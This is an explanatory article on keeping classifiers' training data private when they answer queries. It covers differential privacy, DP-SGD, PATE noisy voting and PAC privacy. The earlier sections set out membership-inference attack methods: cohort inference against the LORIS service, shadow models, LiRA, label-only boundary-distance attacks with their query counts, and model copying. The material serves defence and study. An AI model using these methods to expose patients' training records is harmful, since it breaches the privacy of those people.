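# Model-agnostic private classification: answering queries without exposing the training data

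## What can a classifier's answers reveal about its training data?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Developers train it on records that people have labelled, and many then offer it as an online service. Users send in a case and get an answer back, but cannot download the model. Model-agnostic private classification is a family of methods that limit how much those answers disclose about the training records. The methods usually add random noise to the answers before release, and their privacy proofs hold whatever learning algorithm or architecture produced the model. Most rely on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that dates from 2006. Newer work uses PAC privacy, which sets the amount of noise by measuring how much a model's answers change when its training data change.

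Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' records to predict who will respond to a cancer drug, and lets outside doctors query it through a web page. The doctors can't see the records or the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned from those records. But the model's answers depend on its parameters, and therefore on the patients' records.

LORIS is a real service of this kind. It runs on a US government website and predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immune checkpoint blockade, a treatment that helps the immune system attack tumours. Its model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of six patient characteristics into a probability. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, queried the public page and used the rounded probabilities it returned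 to approximate LORIS's weights. They then gave those weights to a second model, which they had trained to identify which of six public patient cohorts a classifier was trained on. It assigned a probability of 0.994 to the correct cohort. It also assigned 0.814 to a cohort that LORIS's developers had used only for testing, probably because both came from the same original dataset, and less than 0.05 to each of the other four.

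The attack identified a group of 964 patients but no individual among them. LORIS's code and data were already open, and the attackers needed copies of the candidate cohorts. Still, they learned almost as much from a public web page as they would have from the parameters.

Most research on such leaks concerns single records. Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, even though the attacker usually has the record already. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give the example of a model trained only on records from patients with HIV or cancer, where confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

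### Attacks that use confidence scores

A service can return either a hard label, which names only the predicted class ("responder"), or a confidence score, which adds a probability ("responder, 0.93"). Scores help a doctor decide how far to trust the answer, but they also help an attacker work out which records were in the training data, because models tend to assign higher confidence to those records. The tendency is strongest in overfitted models, which have memorised details of their training records and do much worse on new ones.

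Reza Shokri and colleagues turned this tendency into an attack in 2017. The attacker gathers data resembling the hospital's and trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on chosen parts of it. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so can train another classifier to distinguish the scores of members from those of non-members, then apply it to the real service's scores. The attack succeeded against commercial prediction services from Amazon and Google, and Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, cite this result as evidence that restricting access does not by itself protect the training data.

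On a benchmark of Texas hospital records, the early version caught 86% of members but also flagged about 39% of non-members, according to figures that Jebreel and colleagues compiled. LiRA, a likelihood-ratio test from 2022, compares the target's score for a record with the scores that 32 to 256 shadow models give it. On the same benchmark, it caught 33% of members while flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

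### Attacks that see only labels

Withholding the scores helps protect the training data. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attacked averaged logistic regressions of the LORIS type, they identified cohort membership correctly 91.5% of the time from labels, 99.1% from scores and practically always from parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder test, they tried to detect whether a cohort of 35 patients had joined the 964. They were right 92% of the time using scores but did no better than chance using labels.

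Predicted labels can leak information about individual training records. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly, which works to the extent that the model does better on its training records than on others. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) describe a stronger attack that uses the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Training tends to leave a model's own records further from this boundary, so the attacker alters a record little by little until its label flips and treats a large distance as a sign of membership. Choquette-Choo's group matched the score-based attacks of the time with this method.

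These attacks needed roughly 10,000 queries per record, according to *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), and a service could notice or refuse that much traffic.

More recent work needs far fewer queries. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DHAttack, which moves every image in equal steps toward a completely white picture and counts the steps until the label changes, instead of searching for the nearest point on the boundary. Some images lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them, so the attacker makes the same measurement on 256 shadow models that never trained on the image. If the distance on the target model is unusually large compared with the distances on the shadow models, that suggests the image was in the training data. The attack needs 30 to 50 queries per image, plus 20,000 queries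 made once to label the data for the shadow models.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, DHAttack identified between 1.56% and 2.93% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. None of the earlier label-only attacks in the comparison exceeded 0.34%. These small percentages cover the cases in which the attacker is nearly certain. Averaged over all images, the attack had moderate success, ranking a random member above a random non-member 72 to 75% of the time.

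The target models were badly overfitted, though. One classified every training image correctly but only 76% of new ones. Li and colleagues attacked two traffic-sign models whose accuracy fell by only seven or eight points on new images. At the same false-positive rate, they identified 0.16% and 0.68% of members, and the ranking figure dropped to about 57%.

Limiting the queries about any one record does not fully protect it either. Oksuz and colleagues used up to a million queries to build a copy of the target, then attacked the copy offline, where they could test any number of records. On the Texas hospital data, their membership guesses were 76.6% accurate, compared with 81.0% when they attacked the original. This target, too, was deliberately and heavily overfitted. A service can also reveal the boundary distance unintentionally. Some services return an explanation with each label, such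 as an altered input that would have received a different label. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) measured how far the altered input lay from the original. They reached up to 82% accuracy on the Texas data with one query per record, after calibrating on a few dozen records of known membership. On a census dataset where the model generalised well, they did no better than chance.

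How worried should the hospital be? Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks and concluded that none was a realistic threat. Each failed at least one of their tests: that the target not be overfitted, that it be accurate enough for someone to deploy, that positive findings be reliable, and that the attack be affordable. Their point about reliability is the most useful. If a share p of the candidate records are members, the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct is

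p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the proportion of members that the attack flags (the true-positive rate) and FPR the proportion of non-members that it flags (the false-positive rate). With DHAttack's best result, 2.93% against 0.1%, about 97% of accusations are correct when half the candidates are members. The figure is 77% when one candidate in ten is a member and 23% when one in a hundred is.

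The review is right that headline attack accuracies from balanced tests on overfitted models overstate the danger. It also concludes that the loss of accuracy from formal defences is unwarranted, which is harder to accept for a hospital. LiRA's precision on the Texas records stays above 95% even when only one candidate in ten is a member, and the main objection to it is the computation needed to train shadow models. The failure of 13 known attacks also doesn't limit how well a future attack could work.

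### Differential privacy

Differential privacy supplies such a limit. It restricts how far any output can depend on any one record, and it makes no assumption about what the attacker knows or does. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

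Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely an outcome can become because one person's record is present. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, often 10⁻⁵. The probabilities come from M's random noise. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same query, so it cannot meet the definition with a small δ if one record could change any answer.

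Once M has released an output, no further computation on it can weaken the guarantee, provided the computation does not use the data again. This post-processing property holds because any conclusion drawn from the output corresponds to some set E of outputs, and the inequality covers every E. Rounding the output, publishing it or training a new model on it therefore leaves ε and δ unchanged.

A membership guess is itself a computation on the output, so the definition limits it as well. *That which we call private* (2019) states the basic inequality: TPR is at most e^ε × FPR + δ. Exchanging the roles of members and non-members gives a second one, that 1 − FPR is at most e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. Now let a fair coin decide whether the record goes into the training set. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Adding the two inequalities and solving for that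 average gives

success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε),

the form that Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use to compare guarantees.

| ε (with δ = 10⁻⁵) | Highest possible success from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits an equivalent bound to Humphries and colleagues and notes that some cases reach it exactly, so no tighter general bound exists. The bound holds even for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

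Assuming even odds of membership is a convention, and *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) warns that a measure built on it can mislead when members are rare. The definition also covers other odds. Leaving aside δ, an output can multiply the odds that a record is a member by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, a 10% probability of membership can rise to about 23%. An attacker who accepts one false alarm per thousand non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members, well below what DHAttack achieved on unprotected models. Groups get less protection because, with δ = 0, the corresponding ε for a cohort of 35 patients is 35 times as large. A guarantee for individuals may therefore offer little protection against an attack like the one on LORIS.

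### Private training and private prediction

A hospital can apply differential privacy at either of two points. Private training applies it to the model's parameters, which the hospital can then publish. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. Anyone may then query the model without limit, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

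The noise can make a model's predictions much worse. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained logistic regressions privately at ε = 1, the chance that the model ranked a responder above a non-responder in the largest cohort fell from 74% to 58%. At ε = 10 it was 73%, but the formal guarantee at that level puts almost no limit on how accurately an attacker can guess whether someone was in the training data.

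Private prediction keeps the model hidden and protects only its answers. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to need less noise than protecting the parameters. First, an image classifier may have millions of parameters but return a prediction over only a thousand classes. Second, a small change in the training data can change the parameters a lot while barely affecting the predictions.

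Dwork and Feldman formalized the idea in 2018, remarking that a prediction interface would suffice for most purposes in medical diagnostics. Their interface holds a dataset S and answers questions one after another, and the questioner may use all earlier answers to choose the next question. The interface is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the complete sequence of questions and answers satisfies the definition with respect to S, whatever strategy the questioner follows. Protecting the whole sequence matters because attacks like DHAttack combine dozens of labels that each disclose little.

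Most of the analysis concerns a single answer. It extends to many answers through composition, the rule for how privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. Under this approach, the hospital has a finite privacy budget, so it must eventually stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

In return, the hospital may need far less data. Dwork and Feldman consider, for instance, learning a cut-off on a scale of N points, such as the blood-sugar level above which to flag a patient. With δ = 0, the number of examples needed for private training grows with the logarithm of N, while the number needed for their method of making a single private prediction does not depend on N.

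Under both approaches, the guarantee protects the people whose records are in the training set, but not the person asking the question. A doctor who submits a new patient's details to the hospital's page reveals them to the hospital in readable form, and the definition does not limit what the hospital may do with them. Hiding the question from the operator is a separate problem that calls for cryptographic tools, such as computing on encrypted data. The operator also holds the training records and, in private prediction, an unprotected model, so the guarantee no longer holds if that model leaks.

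## What makes a privacy mechanism independent of the model?

The hospital may use logistic regression this year and switch next year to boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. If its privacy proof relied on properties of logistic regression, the hospital would need a new proof, which might not exist. The proof for a model-agnostic mechanism would still hold after the switch.

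The procedure A includes every step that turns a set of training records and a query into a label. The mechanism runs A on sets of records it selects, collects the labels and releases a noisy answer. It is model-agnostic if that answer meets the privacy guarantee for every possible A. The proof can therefore use only the labels and how the mechanism divided the records among the runs, not the model's architecture, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters).

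*Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) applied the term to classifiers in this sense. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) calls such a mechanism a privacy wrapper. The wrapper is meant for programs submitted by analysts whom the data holder doesn't trust, so its guarantee must hold even if A is badly written or malicious.

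Most differentially private mechanisms start from sensitivity, the most that one record can change an output across all possible datasets. For a number with sensitivity Δ, adding noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale Δ/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. A count of diabetic patients has Δ = 1 because one record changes it by at most one, but a classifier's answer has no such obvious bound.

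### Adding noise to a model's scores

One way to get a bound is to restrict the model. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, tested a method that adds noise to the logits, the raw scores that a model gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Its proof assumes a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training must minimise the average loss over N records plus λ times a penalty on large weights. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped), with a slope that never exceeds a constant K. The penalty must curve upward at a guaranteed minimum rate, and every input vector must have length at most 1.

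Replacing one record changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2K/N. The penalty makes the training objective curve upward at a rate of at least λ, so its minimum, where training ends, moves by at most 2K/(Nλ). Since no input is longer than 1, the logits move no further than the weights do, which gives the sensitivity bound. For T queries, the method draws a noise vector v with probability density proportional to exp(−β‖v‖), where β = Nλε/(2KT).

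Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records and two classes, and sets λ = 0.01. For the usual logistic loss, K is √2, so the sensitivity is about 0.28. At ε = 1, the noise vector has an average length of 0.57 if the hospital answers one query and 57 if it answers 100. A larger λ would reduce the noise, but it would push the weights toward zero and worsen the fit. In van der Maaten and Hannun's tests on handwritten digits, this method did poorly at almost every setting.

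A deep network is neither linear nor convex in its parameters. Its loss has many minima, and changing one record can lead training to a different one, so the argument above does not bound how far the logits move.

### Adding noise during training

DP-SGD gets its bound by changing the training procedure. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise to the finished parameters instead. They rejected the idea because there is generally no "useful, tight characterization" of how those parameters depend on the data, and worst-case noise would ruin the model. Their algorithm protects each training step:

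1. Pick each record at random with a small probability q.
2. For each picked record, compute a separate gradient, the vector that shows how its loss changes with each parameter.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by the expected number of picked records.
5. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the result.

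Adding or removing one record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, whatever the network computes. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, tracks the privacy loss over all the steps. With q = 1%, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same run.

DP-SGD doesn't need a convex loss, so it suits many neural networks, but its proof requires training to consist of clipped, noisy gradient steps. Training boosted trees involves choosing questions that split the records into groups, and there is no fixed set of parameters whose gradients the hospital could clip. Boosted trees therefore need their own private algorithm and proof. A frozen model's parameters no longer change, so it has no training steps to protect.

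Even some neural networks must be altered before they can be trained with DP-SGD. Batch normalisation, a common component, rescales the signals from each record using averages over the whole batch, so each record's gradient depends on the other records. Van der Maaten and Hannun had to replace it in an image network.

### Why deep networks lack a useful bound

In *Private Evaluation of High-Dimensional Functions*, Afzali, Ashtiani and Smith (2026) distinguish two obstacles. A trustworthy sensitivity bound may be unavailable, or it may be too large to be useful. For a single hard label, the second is the problem. When the label is 0 or 1, a bound is always available because the sensitivity cannot exceed 1. In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) use this bound for their baseline, which adds Laplace noise of scale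 1/ε to the label and releases 1 if the result is above 0.5.

That mechanism is already model-agnostic, but it is nearly useless. The noise flips the label with probability ½ × e^(−ε/2), which is 30% for a single answer at ε = 1. If 100 answers share that ε equally, the noise flips each one 49.8% of the time. Independence from the model is therefore easy to obtain but much harder to combine with accurate answers.

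To justify adding less noise, the hospital would have to show that a particular answer barely depends on any one record. Local sensitivity measures this dependence as the most that the answer could change if one record in the actual dataset changed. Calculating it exactly would require considering every record that someone might add and the model that training would then produce, which Wicker and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. They note that a related problem, checking whether small changes to an input can alter a trained network's label, is already NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

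Knowing the local sensitivity wouldn't be enough either, because the amount of noise could reveal something about the data. The standard remedy, smooth sensitivity, also accounts for datasets that differ in two or more records.

Wicker and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. At each training step, they assume that up to k added records push every parameter as far as gradient clipping allows, and they allow for the removal of up to k others. This gives a range for each parameter. If the label stays the same throughout those ranges, no such change to the data could have altered it. The method reduced the noise by up to a factor of ten, but its proof depends on clipped gradient training. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended it to numerical predictions in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, and they acknowledge that it still covers fewer models than other private training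 methods do.

### Splitting the records or measuring stability

The hospital has two main ways to avoid needing a sensitivity bound for the model. The first is to split its records into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each. *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) does this in PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), where the teachers vote on each label and the mechanism adds noise to the vote counts. One record can change only one teacher's vote, so at most two counts change, each by one, whether the teachers are decision trees or neural networks.

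The price is that each teacher learns from only a fraction of the data. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, studied how far extra computation can make up for this. Differential privacy requires an answer to withstand changes to roughly t records, where t grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε. Their method trains models on overlapping subsets, chosen so that at least one subset avoids any given t records. For the 964 patients in the LORIS cohort and an illustrative t = 20, the options for a yes-or-no label include these:

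| Subsets used for training | Training runs | Records per run |
|---|---|---|
| 21 separate parts | 21 | about 46 |
| Every pair from 22 parts | 231 | about 88 |
| Every subset that omits 20 records | about 10⁴¹ | 944 |

Steinke and Steinke also proved that this trade-off is close to the best possible for a differentially private mechanism that must work with every function, so a better voting rule cannot remove it. In van der Maaten and Hannun's study, splitting was the only method that treated the model as a pure black box, and they suspect that this flexibility makes its guarantees too pessimistic for any particular model.

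The alternative is to measure stability. Under PAC privacy, Zhu and colleagues train models on many random halves of a pool of records and set the noise according to how much the models' predictions differ. They need no sensitivity bound because PAC privacy's guarantee limits an attacker's success when the secret training set is chosen at random from those halves, whereas differential privacy covers every possible dataset. Steinke and Steinke's limit concerns differential privacy, so it doesn't apply here.

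### How far the independence extends

The most familiar kind of independence is from the model's architecture. For example, Papernot and colleagues used PATE with random forests, a tree-based method, on medical data.

The proof can also cover the rest of the training pipeline, including the choice of settings such as tree depth. Zhu and colleagues allow tuning, architecture search and automatic model selection, provided that each run uses only its own subset. The hospital could easily break this condition by comparing settings on all its records and then giving every teacher the best ones, because one patient could then influence every vote. Van der Maaten and Hannun left the leakage from tuning out of their analysis for simplicity, so their reported ε values do not include it.

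These proofs also do not depend on the format of the data. The logit method needs numerical inputs of limited length, whereas splitting needs only a rule for what counts as one person's data. For example, all of a patient's scans must go in the same part, because otherwise that patient could change several votes.

The type of output matters more. Voting works well when the output comes from a short list of labels. Bassily and colleagues extended their method to scores between 0 and 1 by rounding them to a grid, which works well when the models' scores fall close together. Linder and colleagues handle any number from a finite range, and Afzali and colleagues handle vectors. For vectors, the number of records the mechanism must be able to remove while the answer stays stable grows roughly as the number of coordinates to the power 2.5, so going from one coordinate to ten multiplies it by about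 300.

Zhu and colleagues return only hard labels. Models trained on different subsets often agree on the class while giving it different probabilities, so protecting the probabilities would take more noise.

Both splitting and PAC privacy require training many models and running every query through all of them, so the hospital can't apply either method to an existing model trained on all its records. Zhu and colleagues fix the random seeds that control training, because their noise calculation assumes that models differ only through the choice of secret subset. They can publish the seeds without weakening the guarantee. The work per query grows with the square of the number of classes, and their largest task had 100 classes.

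### Three models behind one wrapper

Zhu and colleagues used the same mechanism with three kinds of classifier. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. A Wide-ResNet, an image network with 36.5 million parameters, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. BERT-Small, a text model with 28.8 million parameters, predicted whether film reviews were positive.

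For each task, the researchers drew 128 subsets, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a model on each. They picked one subset at random as the secret. To answer a query, they took the label from the secret subset's model, added noise based on the disagreement among all 128 models, and released the class with the highest noisy value. Only the training code differed between tasks. The researchers chose XGBoost's settings by repeated tests within each subset, trained the image network on altered and blended photographs, and set aside a tenth of each subset to decide when to stop training the text model.

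The privacy bound was also the same for all three. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query, a cap on how much information each answer may reveal about the secret subset, an attacker starting from even odds can identify membership at most 51.08% of the time after a million queries. Accuracy varied widely:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at 2⁻³² nats per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | XGBoost | 87.2% | 85.8% |
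| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| Film reviews | BERT-Small | 85.1% | 69.1% |

The noise reduced XGBoost's accuracy only slightly because models trained on different halves of the census data usually gave the same answer. The text models disagreed more often. Architecture explains only part of the difference, since the same Wide-ResNet lost almost 22 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each.

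Splitting has the same limitation. Bassily and colleagues' method guarantees privacy for every query, but guarantees accuracy only if the teachers clearly agree on all but a preset number of queries. Splitting the 25,000 training reviews among 100 teachers would give each one 250, compared with about 12,500 for each model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A text model trained from scratch would probably learn little from 250 reviews, so the votes would be much less accurate, though just as private.

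## How does noisy voting make a prediction private?

Noisy voting confines each record to one teacher among many, then adds enough noise to the vote counts to hide what any one teacher did. The general method, sample-and-aggregate, comes from a 2007 paper by Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith. Dwork and Feldman trace its use on model predictions to a 2014 project on predicting clicks, which ended when the Silicon Valley lab behind it closed. The hospital would proceed as follows:

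1. Divide the records into K parts that do not overlap, keeping each patient's records together.
2. Train one teacher on each part, using any learning method.
3. When a doctor sends a query, ask every teacher for a label and count the votes for each class.
4. Add random noise to each count.
5. Release the class with the highest noisy count.

The hospital carries out steps 1 and 2 once and repeats the rest for every query. The teachers and their exact votes stay hidden.

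### Why one record moves only one vote

If two datasets differ only in one patient's record, and that record is in part 17, then only teacher 17 can differ between them. Teacher 17 may be a completely different model, but it still casts one vote, so the change can at most lower one count by one and raise another by one.

This argument depends on how the hospital divides the records. If the hospital sorted its patients by surname and cut the list into equal parts, removing one patient would shift others across the later boundaries and change many teachers. The hospital can avoid this by assigning each patient using only that patient's own information, such as a scrambled version of their ID number.

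The argument holds however teacher 17 changes, so it would still hold if every record in part 17 changed. A group of 35 patients in the same part therefore gets the same ε as a single patient, although random assignment will usually scatter the group across parts. Papernot and colleagues note that the parts can also follow existing boundaries, such as those between organisations that can't pool their data because of regulation or competition. If each part held one hospital's records, the guarantee would cover that hospital's entire dataset.

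Counting votes without noise does not make a prediction private. When the two leading classes are one vote apart, a single changed vote can reverse the result. Someone who knew every other record could then tell from the released label which of the two datasets the hospital holds.

### Three ways to randomise the vote

Dwork and Feldman randomise the choice of winner directly. With two classes, their method picks each class with probability proportional to exp(ε × votes / 2), so a class that leads by v votes wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−εv/2)). One record can change the lead by at most two votes, so the probability of either answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This makes a single answer ε-differentially private with δ = 0.

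They also calculate that 6 × ln(4/α)/ε teachers are enough to keep the overall error below α if some rule in the class being learned labels every case correctly and each teacher errs on at most α/4 of cases. For 5% error, that means 27 teachers at ε = 1 and 263 at ε = 0.1, each wrong on at most 1.25% of cases.

The original PATE adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to every count. Two counts can change by one each, so an answer is 2γ-differentially private. Papernot and colleagues used a scale of 20 for their image experiments, which gives ε = 0.1 per answer.

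In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) switched to Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and called the result GNMax. Gaussian noise produces very large values less often than Laplace noise does. This matters most when there are many classes, because each class gets its own noise. With 150 classes, a large noise value could make any of the 149 losing classes win.

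Gaussian noise calls for a different way of measuring privacy. Compare the probability of some noisy count under the two datasets. The ratio grows without limit as the count becomes more extreme, so no finite ε covers every possible count when δ = 0. Yet the extreme counts almost never occur. Rényi differential privacy takes this into account by using a weighted average of the ratio instead of its maximum. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the two datasets, the Rényi divergence of order λ is

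1/(λ − 1) × ln of the average of (P(x)/Q(x))^(λ−1),

where the average is over outputs drawn from P. A mechanism satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi differential privacy if this quantity never exceeds r for any two datasets that differ in one record. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and as λ goes to infinity the measure becomes the ordinary worst-case ε.

Rényi privacy losses are easy to work with because those of successive answers can be added at any fixed order λ. A total of r at that order converts into ordinary differential privacy with ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). The hospital can try several orders and keep the smallest ε.

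For Gaussian noise on one count that changes by one, r is λ/(2σ²). A switched vote changes two counts, which doubles r to λ/σ². Picking the highest noisy count is post-processing, so it does not increase r. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single answer has ε ≈ 0.17. Since this bound already covers the noisy counts, the hospital could release them too, which would show the doctor roughly how much the teachers agreed.

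### A clear vote and a close one

Suppose 250 teachers vote on whether a patient will respond to the drug, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with σ = 40 to each class's vote count. The losing class wins if its noise exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of about 57, so a lead of 230 votes is about four standard deviations and a lead of 10 is less than a fifth of one. The exact probability that the losing class wins is ½ × erfc(lead/(2σ)), where erfc is a standard function that measures the tails of the Gaussian curve. With more than two classes, adding up this term for every losing class gives an upper limit on the probability that the leader loses.

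| Vote | Chance of the wrong winner | Same chance after one teacher switches to the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | 0.0024% | 0.0028% |
| 130 to 120 | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The noise leaves the 240–10 result unchanged but makes the 130–120 result close to random. The close vote is also unreliable with other kinds of noise. At ε = 0.1 per answer, the exponential and Laplace votes would each return the minority label about 38% of the time. This hurts accuracy less than it might seem, because a label that 120 of 250 teachers reject was already doubtful.

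### Why agreement lowers the cost

The bound λ/σ² on privacy loss is the same for both votes, 0.0125 at order 20. For the 240–10 vote, this is far higher than the actual loss. A switched vote raises the chance of the minority label by about a sixth, so an attacker who saw that label would learn something. But that label comes up only once in about 42,000 answers. Otherwise the attacker sees the majority label, whose probability hardly changes.

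Data-dependent accounting uses this. For each query, the hospital uses the erfc formula to bound the probability q that a label other than the leading one wins. Papernot and colleagues proved a theorem that converts q into a Rényi privacy loss, which shrinks toward zero as q does. The hospital then counts the smaller of this loss and λ/σ². At order 20, the 240–10 vote counts for about 0.00003, roughly 400 times less than the worst case of 0.0125. The 130–120 vote still counts for the full 0.0125.

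The savings can be large enough to make an otherwise meaningless guarantee meaningful. In the original PATE, standard composition gave ε ≈ 5.80 for 100 answers about handwritten digits, while data-dependent accounting gave 2.04. For 1,000 answers about photographed house numbers, ε fell from about 26 to 8.19.

Even these figures overestimate the privacy loss. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for each class's chance of winning a Gaussian vote, which can be used to calculate the exact Rényi divergence between any two given sets of counts. The divergence is about 0.00002 for the 240–10 vote and 0.008 for the 130–120 vote. A guarantee would need the largest divergence over every pair of neighbouring vote counts. Chadha and colleagues did not attempt that search because there are too many pairs when there are many classes.

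### Keeping the cost itself private

The hospital can't simply publish the ε that data-dependent accounting produces, because it calculated that number from the teachers' votes. An attacker who knew every other patient's record could train the teachers with and without the target's record, calculate ε in each case and see which result matched the published one.

The obvious fix is to add noise to ε in proportion to the most that one record could ever change it. But a record can change its teacher's vote on every query, so this worst case is large. Papernot and colleagues use smooth sensitivity instead, in three steps:

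1. Calculate how much the total cost could change if one teacher changed its votes.
2. Repeat the calculation for votes that differ from the real ones by the changes of d teachers, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiply each result by e^(−βd), where β is a small constant.
3. Take the largest of these values and add Gaussian noise to the cost in proportion to it.

The method is safe because the discount in step 2 is gradual. Changing one record therefore changes the amount of noise by a factor of at most e^β, so the noise itself reveals little about that record.

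In an experiment on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the unprotected total averaged ε = 2.00. Publishing it safely raised the total to 2.52, and the noise on the published figure had a standard deviation of 0.385. The original PATE paper reported its ε values without this noise. The 2018 paper also chose some of its settings with unrestricted access to the data and did not count this toward ε, which by its own account makes the results somewhat optimistic.

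A hospital that wants to promise a particular ε before it opens the service cannot count on these savings, since it doesn't know what doctors will ask or how the teachers will vote. Stopping once the measured privacy loss reaches a limit wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the stopping time would also depend on the votes.

### Declining contested queries

Close votes use the most privacy budget and are the least likely to produce the right label, so it makes sense not to answer those queries. The confident aggregator, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the largest vote count and compares the result with a threshold. If the noisy count is below the threshold, the aggregator returns no label. Otherwise it runs the usual Gaussian vote with a smaller standard deviation, σ₂.

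The check must also be private, because whether the hospital answers depends on the records. One record changes the largest count by at most one, so the check adds a privacy loss of λ/(2σ₁²). For the digits, with 250 teachers, the researchers set the threshold at 200 votes, σ₁ at 150 and σ₂ at 40. At order λ = 20, the check then adds a loss of 0.0004, about 1/28 of the loss that answering the 130–120 vote would add.

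The check adds to the privacy loss on every query, so σ₁ is set very large, which makes the filter crude. With these settings, a class with 240 votes passes 61% of the time and one with 130 votes passes 32% of the time. The mechanism answered about 283 of the 640 digits submitted. The total privacy loss was the ε = 2.00 mentioned above, whereas counting every answer at the worst-case rate would have given about 3.2.

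The confident aggregator suited its original purpose, labelling public data to train a new model. Skipping an image does little harm in that setting, and the labels that pass the filter are more often correct. In some of the 2018 experiments, models trained on the private labels almost always did better than models trained on the same number of non-private labels. But a doctor who asks about a patient and gets no answer is worse off. The patients on whom the teachers disagree are also likely to be the unusual ones, for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

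### The original results and the 2018 improvements

Both PATE papers used the votes to label public data and then trained a new model, the student, on those labels. The accuracy figures below are for the student. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Adult is the census-income task and Glyph contains images of 150 typed symbols. Glyph had 5,000 teachers and the other tasks had 250 each. The values of δ were 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph.

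| Task | Voting method | Queries answered | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
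| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
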